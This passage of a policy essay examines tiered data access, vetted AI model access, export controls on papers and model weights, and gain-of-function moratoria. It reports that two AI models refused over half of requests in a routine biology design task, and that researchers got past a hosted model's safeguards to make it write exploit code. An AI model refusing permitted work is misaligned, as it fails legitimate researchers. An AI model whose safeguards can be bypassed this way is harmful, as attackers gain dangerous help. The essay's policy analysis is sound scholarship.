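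The arrangement also covers what happens later, which nobody could say in the botulinum case. IBBIS can release material once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS had to stop. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. As far as Microsoft knows, this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information. Others can reuse the channel, and a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), used it in July for its supplementary data.

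IBBIS had a much easier task than the US government had in 2012. The authors wanted the restriction and had plenty of time to arrange it. The people who needed the details most urgently, the makers of the screening software, already had them. No country had contributed virus samples and so expected to see the results. As a private organisation, IBBIS is also less exposed to freedom-of-information laws, which mostly cover public bodies, although they might apply to an approved user at a state university.

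Giving access only to vetted people still takes money and effort. For *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Carter and Butchello (2026) interviewed a small, unnamed international organisation that holds very similar material. The organisation expected to spend staff time on every applicant and to need lawyers, partly because of export controls.

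Deciding what to restrict is also hard. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA manufacturer that worked with Microsoft, described how an earlier report on the project was reviewed. The reviewers disagreed widely, and their opinions reflected their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious tended to have the most influence, because information was removed until everyone was satisfied. A restricted tier could make this worse, because a reviewer who would hesitate to delete a dataset may not hesitate to restrict it, even though most readers lose access either way.

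A journal's endorsement also matters only to people who want to publish in journals. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the same workshop that many developers of biological AI tools don't care about publications and post their models online.

### Sorting pathogen data by risk

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling data before developers can train on it. Maiwald, who led the protein-model experiments described in the previous section, co-wrote it. Data filtering fails if anyone can download the filtered-out data and add it back for $80, but new experimental data on dangerous viruses is expensive to produce and needs expertise, so there are fewer sources to control. Co-author Jassi Pannu told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should be able to get such data,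 but there should be a record of everyone who downloads it.

The proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels. They resemble the biosafety levels of laboratories in name only.

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Proposed condition for access | Main safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
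| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Logs of who used what, limits on bulk downloads, alerts for unusual behaviour |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Accredited identity | The above, plus physical security keys and hidden marks that help trace leaks |
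| 3 | What makes viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use | The above, plus work inside a secure research environment |
| 4 | How variants of possible pandemic viruses become worse than the known natural ones | Screening in advance | The above, plus stricter identity checks and a record of where data came from |

New results like those in the ferret papers would probably belong at level 4. The papers would stay public, because the rules would cover only newly created data.

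In a secure research environment, approved researchers send their code to the data, and staff check the results before anything leaves. OpenSAFELY, which researchers use to study health records in England, already works this way. At the highest levels, the environment would also stop researchers from removing the raw weights of models trained on hazardous data. Training a large model would take much more computing power than these environments usually have, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a platform that small laboratories could use.

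Under the proposal, an independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, so that the main funder of the research would not also be its judge, as the NIH was in 2012. The rules would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Applicants would get a decision by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to a neutral body. These protections address a complaint about the NIH committees that control access to human genetic data, which can take months to decide and whose decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal.

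In 2012, Inglesby opposed publishing Fouchier's paper and Imperiale favoured it, but both have since worked on the data levels with some of the proposal's authors. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a related 2026 article in *Science*, argues that open access has generally served science well and that governments should regularly reassess even the narrow restrictions it proposes.

The levels rest on Bloomfield and colleagues' expectation that data on what a virus does will be much more useful to a dangerous model than its genetic sequence alone. That expectation may be wrong, since they acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can work out the rest from data at level 1, restricting data at levels 3 and 4 will achieve less. The scheme would also need similar rules in every country with significant biological research, because people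 anywhere can use a dataset that is open in one country.

An epidemic would severely test the access levels. The March 2026 blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* examines how they would have worked early in that outbreak. The proposal would lift restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. This is sensible for most of an epidemic but less helpful at the start, when officials may still disagree about whether the outbreak is significant. Research on related viruses could also stay restricted until somebody thought to release it.

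### Hosting a model is already vetted access

A company that hosts its model already has most of the controls over access that the US government lacked in 2012. It can check who opens an account, limit how much each person uses the model, give some people more access than others, watch for misuse and ban customers. A scientist who received the full flu paper would have kept it whatever the government later learned about him, whereas a user of a hosted model gets only the model's answers, one at a time.

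Carter and Butchello turn this into a rule for biological AI tools. They sort tools into four risk levels and ask for more checks at each level:

- **Very low risk:** anyone may download the model.
- **Low risk:** users need a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group.
- **Medium risk:** users also need a reason for access, and someone checks their identity more carefully, for example by video call, and looks for publications or other signs that they belong to the scientific community.
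- **High risk:** users also need a specific project, which someone confirms through grant documents or a colleague.

These are the conditions for getting the full model, weights included. If the developer hosts the model and watches how people use it, each tool above the lowest risk level needs only the checks for the next level down, so a high-risk tool is treated as medium-risk. DNA manufacturers ask for more than this when a customer orders something dangerous, often including a biosafety officer's signature, because they ship physical material, while an AI tool supplies only information.

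Several organisations already run similar schemes. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions models that answer dual-use biology questions in more detail, while still blocking help with weapons. OpenAI reviews each applicant's safety and security controls and intended use, and monitors for abuse after granting access. Biohub's *Request for Research Access* form lets researchers apply to use restricted keywords or sequences on its platform, and a review can take up to 30 days. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, but gives the weights only to people who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation.

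Such programmes exist partly because ordinary safeguards can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave AI models three biology tasks. GPT-5.4 and two of Anthropic's models refused every attempt at the one with the most obvious potential for misuse. The two Anthropic models also refused more than half the attempts at a much more routine design task, which is a serious nuisance for biologists doing legitimate work.

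The same tests also show the main weakness of vetting, which is that one company's checks protect people only to the extent that an attacker can't get the same help elsewhere without being checked. Two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, and Google's hosted Gemini 3.1 Pro all rarely refused anything. These models are now several generations old or close to it, but the problem remains.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

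In 2019 OpenAI tried a compromise between hosting a model and releasing it. It published a small version of GPT-2 in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Before the full release, it let four research institutions study the full model under legal agreements, an early case of vetted access to weights. One of them, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI worked on software to detect the model's writing, and reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

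The delay therefore produced some research that might not have happened otherwise, but it did not stop others from getting the capability. In August two computer science graduates from Brown University published their own version of the full-size model, which they said had cost about $50,000 in computing. The lack of known misuse is weak evidence that the delay worked, because there would also have been no misuse to find if the model was harmless.

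*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) set out the disagreement soon after it arose. Sceptics thought that if people wanted a technology enough, another group would build and release it anyway. Others replied that a delay can still help if defenders use the time, as they do in computer security. Another argument for restriction was that developers should practise on a model that might turn out to be harmless, if much more dangerous ones were coming soon. Later events support that argument, since developers had a year of experience with restricted release before OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, which it hosted without releasing the weights.

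A staged release limits access only until the last stage. By the end of 2019 anyone could download the full GPT-2 model, and OpenAI could no longer restrict who used it.

### Who gets through the gate

Critics usually complain that vetting favours rich institutions. Carter and Butchello agree that tests of legitimacy are often biased against newer and poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South. A university email address and a list of publications are easy to check, but many capable people have neither. Some scientists may also hesitate to identify themselves for fear that their research interests will make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

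Their replies are mostly practical. The people who run a scheme can accept a reasonable explanation from an applicant who lacks the usual credentials, have a person rather than software make the decision, and keep access free or cheap. Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, suggested at the National Academies workshop that less well-funded scientists should help design the rules.

Hosting can also widen access. Someone who downloads a large model needs the computers to run it and the skill to set it up, whereas they can use a hosted model through a web browser. For a biologist at a small hospital, a hosted model with a simple identity check may be more useful than weights she can download but can't run. Open weights are therefore not always the fairer choice, but hosting works less well for people who have sensitive data or a poor internet connection, or who live under a government that the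 developer won't serve.

The complaint about power is harder to answer. A developer that controls access can favour its customers, refuse its critics and cite safety when its real motive is commercial. Whittlestone and Ovadya thought that well-established procedures and institutions could prevent much of this, because developers would no longer be the only judges of their own reasons. That is right in principle, but current programmes provide little of it. OpenAI offers its biology programme only to institutions that already have service agreements with it, which excludes small laboratories that aren't customers. Applicants go through their account representative, and OpenAI's description of the programme mentions no deadline for a decision and no appeal.

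An independent platform could let someone other than the seller decide who gets access. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, has committed to such a platform for its own AI tools. But someone has to pay for the computers, software and staff. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative told the National Academies workshop that academics and small companies could not afford to, and that governments would have to help. If the US government ran the platform, some foreign scientists might find it hard to take part, which would repeat the problem with Indonesia. A platform run by an international body, with published criteria and a right of appeal, seems the best option, though it would be slow to set up.

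### What outsiders can't do without the weights

Even a generous hosting programme rules out some research. Users can test how a hosted model answers, but they usually can't examine its weights or find out how easily someone could undo its safeguards. They also can't repeat an experiment once the developer has changed or retired the model. If a hosted service allows fine-tuning, the developer still decides what users can change and see.

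These losses also matter for ordinary science. Most journals and many funders require authors to share their data and tools, and several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees had to negotiate with publishers over what they could withhold. A reviewer can judge a new modelling technique from the code alone, but also needs the weights, or at least a way to run them, to check what the finished model can do. Carter and Butchello therefore want access schemes to treat peer review, replication and further development as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible.

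A developer can give vetted researchers the weights under a licence that forbids sharing. The NSABB wanted something similar for the flu details, and both approaches have the same weakness, because each added recipient makes a leak more likely. Suppose each research group has a 1 percent chance of ever leaking the file. The chance of at least one leak is about 18 percent with 20 groups and 87 percent with 200. Signatures and training may lower the risk for each group, but after even one leak the developer can't recall the copies.

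It would be safer to let outside researchers work on the weights inside a protected computer system that keeps them from exporting the file, much as Bloomfield and colleagues propose for pathogen data. They could examine a model in depth and even alter it, and the developer could still end their access. The researchers would depend on whoever ran the system for computing power and permission, so someone other than the developer should run it when the research might embarrass the developer.

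## Export licences for papers and for weights

Most schemes for vetted access are voluntary, but export control law is compulsory. Governments require a licence to export certain goods, mainly those with both civilian and military uses. In the EU and the US, the requirement also covers the know-how for making or using those goods, so an email can count as an export. The Dutch government applied this law to a scientific paper in 2012, and the US government applied it to two AI models in 2026.

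### Fouchier's licence

Many Dutch officials wanted to block Fouchier's paper outright but had no legal power to do so, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*. The article centres on an interview with Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who helped develop the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity.

The officials did have an EU regulation on dual-use exports. It controlled a list of items that included H5N1, along with technology for developing or producing anything on the list. *Science* is an American journal, so the government held that sending it the manuscript would export controlled technology from the EU. It treated Fouchier as the exporter because an author can withdraw an article at any time before publication.

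Fouchier at first refused to apply for a licence. If he had published without one, he might have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. He applied under protest on 24 April 2012 and received the licence three days later, without conditions. His paper appeared in June.

The decision was probably quick because the main argument was already over. The NSABB had voted for publication in March, and the US government had accepted its advice. An earlier version of the manuscript had also left the Netherlands by October 2011, when the journal and the board both had copies. In April, the Dutch government could still keep the paper from the public, but much of the export had already happened.

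Export licensing is a poor fit for scientific papers. Licensing officers normally ask who will receive an item and what they will use it for, but anyone can read a journal article. Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, asks who the exporter is when an editor in one country sends a manuscript to reviewers in several others, and whether each step needs its own licence. Van der Bruggen thought that an author who published in a Dutch journal would formally need no licence, although the article might spread around the world within minutes.

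An official who can't choose the readers can only say yes or no to publication, which was the choice the NSABB faced in March 2012. Charatsis suggests that the government may really have wanted to delay publication everywhere while it weighed the risks. A licence requirement works for that purpose, as long as the author obeys it.

### Who decides what is basic research

Fouchier and his employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, went to court to overturn the principle that scientists need export licences to publish. On 20 September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. The case depended on two exemptions in the EU regulation, for basic scientific research and for information in the public domain.

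The regulation defines basic scientific research as experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn about the fundamental principles of phenomena, not primarily for a specific practical purpose. Fouchier said his project fit this definition because it was meant to uncover the genetic principles behind airborne spread. He also argued that his methods had been in print since 2000, so he had only used public information in a systematic way. The foreign ministry replied that the overall aim might be fundamental but the individual experiments had practical aims. It added that familiar methods can still produce new results, and that the journals would hardly have accepted the work without them.

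The court agreed with the ministry. It read the exemptions narrowly because the regulation's main purpose is to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It also held that showing how a flu virus can be adapted to spread between mammals is a practical goal. The judges gave priority to monitoring, though they accepted that licensing could delay research or limit access to the most sensitive findings.

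By this reasoning, very little laboratory work would count as basic, because almost any experiment has a practical aim if a court looks at one step at a time. But Fouchier's position was not very consistent either. Van der Bruggen points out that at other times he had described the research as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Scientists often have to describe their work as both basic and practical, because funders like practical benefits.

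Charatsis explains that the regulation's definition is close to one in an OECD manual for measuring what countries spend on research. The manual includes a category called "oriented basic research", which is done in the expectation that it will help with present or future problems. The ferret experiments fit that description well. The manual also notes that governments sometimes classify basic research for security reasons, so research can be basic and still be dangerous. The exemption therefore uses the wrong test, because the purpose of an experiment is a poor guide to what a stranger could do with the results.

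In practice, the scientist must first judge whether the exemption applies, then an export office in the foreign ministry must, and finally a court. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences backed a permanent commission that scientists could consult at any point in a project. The government rejected the idea in October 2014, saying its export control and biosecurity offices already had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that both offices belong to the government and that dual use involves more than exports.

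US export law instead exempts openly published "fundamental research", whether basic or applied, much like NSDD-189. The ferret research could therefore be exempt in Wisconsin but need a licence in Rotterdam. Researchers who agree to restrict access to their results can lose the US exemption, which probably explains the all-or-nothing advice the NSABB heard in 2012.

Treatment also differed within the EU. The regulation applies in every member state, but national authorities issue the licences and interpret the exemptions. Fouchier argued that no other member state would have required a licence for such a paper, but the court dismissed this as hypothetical because he couldn't substantiate it. He may well have been right, since the definition is so vague that two conscientious officials could disagree about the same manuscript. The Dutch courts could have asked the European Court of Justice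 for an interpretation that would apply throughout the EU, but the case ended without one.

The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone publish about 100 papers a year containing information about pathogens on the list. If the government had applied the rule consistently, its export office would have received about two manuscripts a week.

An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the district court's ruling on 15 July 2015. (Charatsis gives 18 July in his main text, but his footnote dates the published decision to the 15th, as does Arms Control Law.) The appeal judges said the district court should never have heard the case, because Fouchier had received his licence without restrictions, had lost nothing except legal fees, and couldn't ask for a ruling just because it might matter in future cases. They did not decide whether the work was basic research or whether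 the government could require a licence.

The Dutch government considered itself vindicated. Van der Bruggen thought the question was still open, although the common view was that researchers had to apply for a licence. He said anyone who wants to challenge the requirement should go to court before applying. A scientist who did that might have to hold back a paper for years, so most may prefer to apply.

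### The exemption for published weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security created the first US export control on model weights. The control applied to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), meaning models whose developers had not published the weights.

According to *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, the control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, including any fine-tuning. Exporting their weights to any country required a licence, although companies from a favoured group of countries could use an exception. For most other recipients, officials would start from a presumption of refusal. The rule also covered foreign models if their developers had trained them on chips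 subject to US export law. The Bureau thought no existing model met the threshold.

The rule left out three kinds of weights:

- weights that their developer had published;
- weights of a closed model built on a published one, if the extra training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10 percent of the total, whichever was higher; and
- weights of any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest published model.

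The last exclusion meant that one company's release could lift the control on other companies' models. For example, if a developer published a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, every closed model trained with less than that would be exempt from the licence requirement. This makes some sense, because there is little point in guarding a weaker model when a stronger one is publicly available. But the number of training operations is a crude measure of what a model can do. Gryphon's rule about published flu methods had a similar weakness.

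A developer that wanted to share its weights with one laboratory in a country outside the favoured group needed a licence that officials expected to refuse, even if the developer insisted on secure storage and a contract that forbade copying. But because the rule excluded published weights, the same developer could post them online without a licence. The laboratory could then download them along with everyone else, and nobody could recall them.

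The exemption comes from a long-standing principle that US export law does not control published information. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) gives the practical reason that nobody can contain weights once they are public. That supports exempting weights that are already on thousands of computers, but it gives little support for exempting the decision to publish them. EU law also exempts public information, but the Dutch government acted before Fouchier's manuscript was published, when it could still be controlled.

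The rule on weights is no longer in force, and the government never enforced it. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the announcement was not a final action. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations until 19 November 2026, when a new regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally rescinded it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission removed the category for model weights. US export law now has no category written for the weights of any model, open or closed.

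Tech Brew reports that the White House's 2026 framework for testing models before release also leaves out open-weight models. It suggests that officials may see little point in reviewing safeguards that anyone can remove. Testing could still show what a model can do without its safeguards, as OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss did. A commentary in Tech Policy Press opposes a ban on open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce the risks.

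### The directive of 12 June 2026

The Commerce Department can act against one company without a category for weights. It can tell the company in a confidential letter that a particular export now needs a licence, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was only for selected partners working on computer security. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

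The letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required the company to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The order took effect at once, and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

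On 26 June the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Their foreign employees could use it too. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promises to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards for testing.

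The directive shows that a hosted model is easy to withdraw and that nationality is a poor test of who is dangerous. A British hospital lost access because it was foreign, while the directive's terms alone would have let an American criminal keep using the model. With better identity checks, Anthropic could have complied without cutting off its American customers, but the rule would have been no better at identifying attackers.

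Anthropic said that many less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot's open-weight line, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the government withdrew a hosted model while people could still download one that could do the same.

The directive's legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. The letter also relied on the idea of a "deemed export", under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US counts as sending it to that person's country.

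A deemed export requires a "release" of the technology, and people who use Fable never see its weights. The Commerce Department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and had said that potential access alone was not a release. The government's best reply is probably that users can distill the model, which means collecting a huge number of its answers and training another model on them. Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough, because export law does not treat giving a foreigner in the US the machine-readable form of a program as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the original code from it.

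Handing over the weights would fit the definition of a release much better than providing hosted access. So the law applies most clearly to unpublished weights. Whether it covers hosted access is disputed, and it exempts published weights.

### Where export controls can still act

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, the places a technology has to pass through before it reaches its users. Khawam is right about publication, and it is reasonable to hope export controls will work if governments can find chokepoints that come early enough. The most plausible ones are the decision to publish and the supply of chips.

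Before publication, the weights are a file on a known company's computers. A government could require a licence before the company posts them, as the Dutch government did with Fouchier's paper. Licensing weights would be easier than licensing virology papers, because few organisations can afford to train the largest models.

An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would destroy open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse at home. Identity checks are a serious problem if each download needs a licence, but less so if officials make one decision about the whole release. The objection about domestic misuse is harder to answer. A permit meant to prevent harm by anyone, anywhere, is really a permit to publish, and a legislature would be more honest to create one openly than to stretch export law. Such a permit would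 also bind only the developers that a government can reach, and Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

Chips are easier to control than files. The R Street Institute, a think tank that called the June directive a bad idea, argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints, because inspectors can track objects by serial number. The November 2026 regulation that abolished the control on weights follows this approach. It requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, even if those companies use the chips only over the internet.

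The threshold in the November regulation equals roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. That is low enough to affect companies that train large models, but running a downloaded model takes far fewer chips. The regulation might therefore delay the next generation of open-weight models and widen the gap between them and hosted ones. It can't affect models that are already public, and it delays harmless models as much as dangerous ones.

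### Free speech and academic freedom

Requiring a licence to publish weights would raise a constitutional problem in the US, where courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people ask permission before they speak. The exemption for published material partly reflects this concern. A separate US sanctions law bars controls on "informational materials", and a company that sued over the June directive argued that this protection covers Fable.

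Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing regime should include free-speech protections. This is sensible, because a fair licensing system would need much the same protections even if weights were not speech. Such a system should have a published standard, written reasons, a short deadline and a quick appeal to a court. Developers would know what they had to show, and officials would find it harder to punish a company they disliked.

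The June directive had few of these protections. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called it "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts". Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. The Dutch procedure was quick, but three years of litigation did not settle whether the government had been entitled to use it.

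Scientists objected to the Dutch licence on grounds of academic freedom. Van der Bruggen recalls that the decision came as a complete surprise and looked like a kind of censorship. The president of the Royal Academy reacted so fiercely that he and other members later regretted the tone. The European Society for Virology warned the president of the European Commission about the effect on the free exchange of scientific information. It was also concerned that screening hundreds of manuscripts would delay findings that health authorities might need urgently.

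For Fouchier's paper this objection is fairly weak, since the licensing decision took three days and changed nothing in the text. The greater harm may be that people avoid some research or keep quiet about it. Fouchier stopped discussing the disputed details in public before the district court ruled. A younger scientist who can't tell whether the exemption applies, and who could go to prison for guessing wrong, has a good reason to choose another subject. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens.

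Too much control can also harm security. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that controlling too much has consequences as serious as controlling too little. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) go further in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, arguing that rules against the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk of such weapons.

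A rule for model weights could exempt most academics by applying only to models trained with more than a set number of operations, as the January 2025 rule did. Few university laboratories could afford 10^26 operations. A developer can also count operations before release, whereas someone has to read a virology paper to judge how dangerous it is. But a high threshold would miss small, specialised models, including biological ones like the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues tested. The risks of such models depend much more on their training data than on their size.

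## Moratoria and the problem of those who do not join

Unlike a licensing office, which decides one case at a time, a moratorium stops a whole kind of work, usually to give people time to agree on rules. There have been three moratoria on gain-of-function research since the ferret experiments. Flu researchers declared the first themselves in 2012, and the US government imposed the other two by withholding funding.

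| | Researchers' pause | Funding pause | Executive Order 14292 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 20 January 2012 | 17 October 2014 | 5 May 2025 |
| Who had to stop | The 39 scientists who signed, plus US agencies that promised to follow | Anyone who needed new federal money for the work | Anyone with federal money for the work |
| What it covered | Making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and experiments with the existing ferret viruses | Making any influenza, SARS or MERS virus more harmful or more transmissible in mammals | Seven kinds of change to any infectious agent or toxin, if the consequences for society could be significant |
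| Projects | No official list | 21 paused, 10 of them later exempted | About 40 suspended, no exemptions |
| Planned length | 60 days | Up to 12 months | 120 days |
| Actual length | 12 months | 38 months | Over 14 months until the new policy, and longer for the suspended projects |

Each halt lasted more than three times as long as planned. Work could not resume until officials had settled the rules, and the delay harmed only the scientists who were waiting.

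### The flu researchers' pause

The 2012 pause began with a letter in *Science* and *Nature*. According to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), Fouchier told an interviewer that he, Kawaoka and Adolfo García-Sastre, a virologist in New York, had started it. He admitted they were worried that a government might stop the research, and said, "It's a pity that it has come to this." The signatories wanted time to explain the benefits of their work at an international meeting and to let governments decide what to do about it.

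Fauci thought 60 days was a reasonable start and said the researchers did not want an open-ended halt. Osterholm praised the pause but thought, correctly, that it was too short to produce an international plan. In February, participants at the WHO's Geneva meeting asked the researchers to keep waiting until the authorities had settled the safety conditions for further work, and the researchers agreed.

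By October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka were arguing in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that scientists should resume work wherever their own government had approved the conditions. Dutch advisers had found the precautions in Rotterdam adequate and Canada had decided to require the highest level of containment, but the US was still undecided. The three thought it unreasonable to make everyone wait for the slowest country.

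The pause ended on those terms on 23 January 2013. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reported that Fouchier planned to restart his non-NIH-funded work within weeks, while Kawaoka had to wait for American rules. The following month, the US health department issued its framework for reviewing such research.

The pause gave governments time to write rules but did not produce an independent assessment of the risks. Ebright called the ending "premature and irresponsible" for that reason, and an editorial in *Nature* agreed that an assessment was still missing, although it said the year had brought closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits. The pause's design was partly at fault, because the letter set no test that the research had to pass, and the people who had stopped work also decided when to resume it.

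### Halting experiments is not halting publication

The January 2012 letter did not mention publication. Both ferret papers came out while the pause was in force, Kawaoka's in May and Fouchier's in June. The two teams did not resume work for the rest of the year, but anyone could read how they had made their viruses.

Halting experiments and halting publication address different dangers. A halt to experiments prevents laboratory accidents and postpones new results. If the virus is already in a freezer, withholding the paper does nothing about that sample, but it makes it harder for an outsider to produce another. The NSABB had worried mainly about outsiders, and a pause on experiments could not stop them from using the papers once they were in print.

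The two American halts also applied to experiments. When the 2014 pause ended, some experts complained that the new rules still did not settle how researchers should report their findings in journals, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. Osterholm gave the example of a study of whether Ebola could become airborne. He thought health officials needed to know the answer but that it should be kept from the public.

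For AI models, the equivalent distinction is between training a model and publishing its weights. A government could stop developers from training more capable models, or it could let them train and host any model but stop them from publishing the weights. The second option is much less restrictive, because developers can still sell access and most users can still use the model. But it doesn't protect against theft of the weights or a hosted model that does damage on its own.

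### The funding pause of 2014

The Obama administration's pause worked through grants and contracts. It stopped contract work but only asked scientists with existing grants to pause (U.S. Government, 2014). It also asked scientists without federal money to join voluntarily. Computer modelling and most monitoring of natural viruses could continue.

The NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected and then discussed with each team which experiments the pause covered. In December 2017 Collins put the total at 21 and said that 10 of them had eventually received money through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. An agency head could grant an exemption only for work that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Epstein stresses the word "urgently", because research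 that was merely necessary could wait for the new policy. Since almost half the projects received exemptions, either the pause had covered too much or the exemptions were too easy to get.

In the meantime, the NSABB and the National Academies were to study the risks and benefits. The U.S. Government (2014) allowed six months for this and another three to write a policy. The board delivered its advice in May 2016, the White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the health department finished its own rules that December. The delay had some value, because the process included Gryphon's risk assessment. Of the three halts, only this one came with funding for a serious study of the question it was meant to settle.

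Collins said the new rules were "just a way of regularizing the process" and not a particularly significant change. Lipsitch called them a small step forward, but thought a proper review should reject such experiments. The department then reviewed only four proposals in seven years, which surprised people who had helped write the policy.

The pause also left the funder to decide which research the pause covered. The NIH was funding research on bat coronaviruses, including work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and concluded that the pause did not apply. It did require the Wuhan laboratory to stop and report if any modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. The NIH has since said that this project could not have produced the virus that causes Covid-19. In a 2021 Senate hearing, Senator Rand Paul and Fauci shouted at each other about whether the agency had paid for gain-of-function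 research. Epstein thinks Paul used the term for any research that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it for research that the NIH had judged to need the special review.

### The suspension of 2025

President Trump's order of May 2025 had a much wider scope. It covered any infectious agent or toxin, and the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) lists seven outcomes, including making an agent resistant to treatment and changing the range of hosts it can infect. The order ended federal funding for such work in China and other countries without adequate oversight, and suspended funding in the United States until the White House science office had written a new policy.

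NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) ruled out requests for exceptions and gave everyone the agency funded 12 days to search their own projects for work that met the definition. In July the agency suspended about 40 awards. At least 22 were for tuberculosis research, according to the Treatment Action Group, an advocacy organisation, and an NIH official had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Forty scientific and biosafety organisations protested in a letter published by the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) that NIH was stopping work long recognised as essential to public health.

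Supporters of a strict ban were unhappy too. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, reports that the list contained almost no virology. Ebright accused NIH staff of having "nullified" the order by not reporting the projects they managed, and said that dozens of studies of SARS, MERS and bird flu should have been on the list. Nobody has shown that the staff left projects out deliberately. Still, a halt prompted by fear of pandemic viruses had mostly stopped other research, and this is a risk whenever hundreds of people must apply a broad definition in a hurry.

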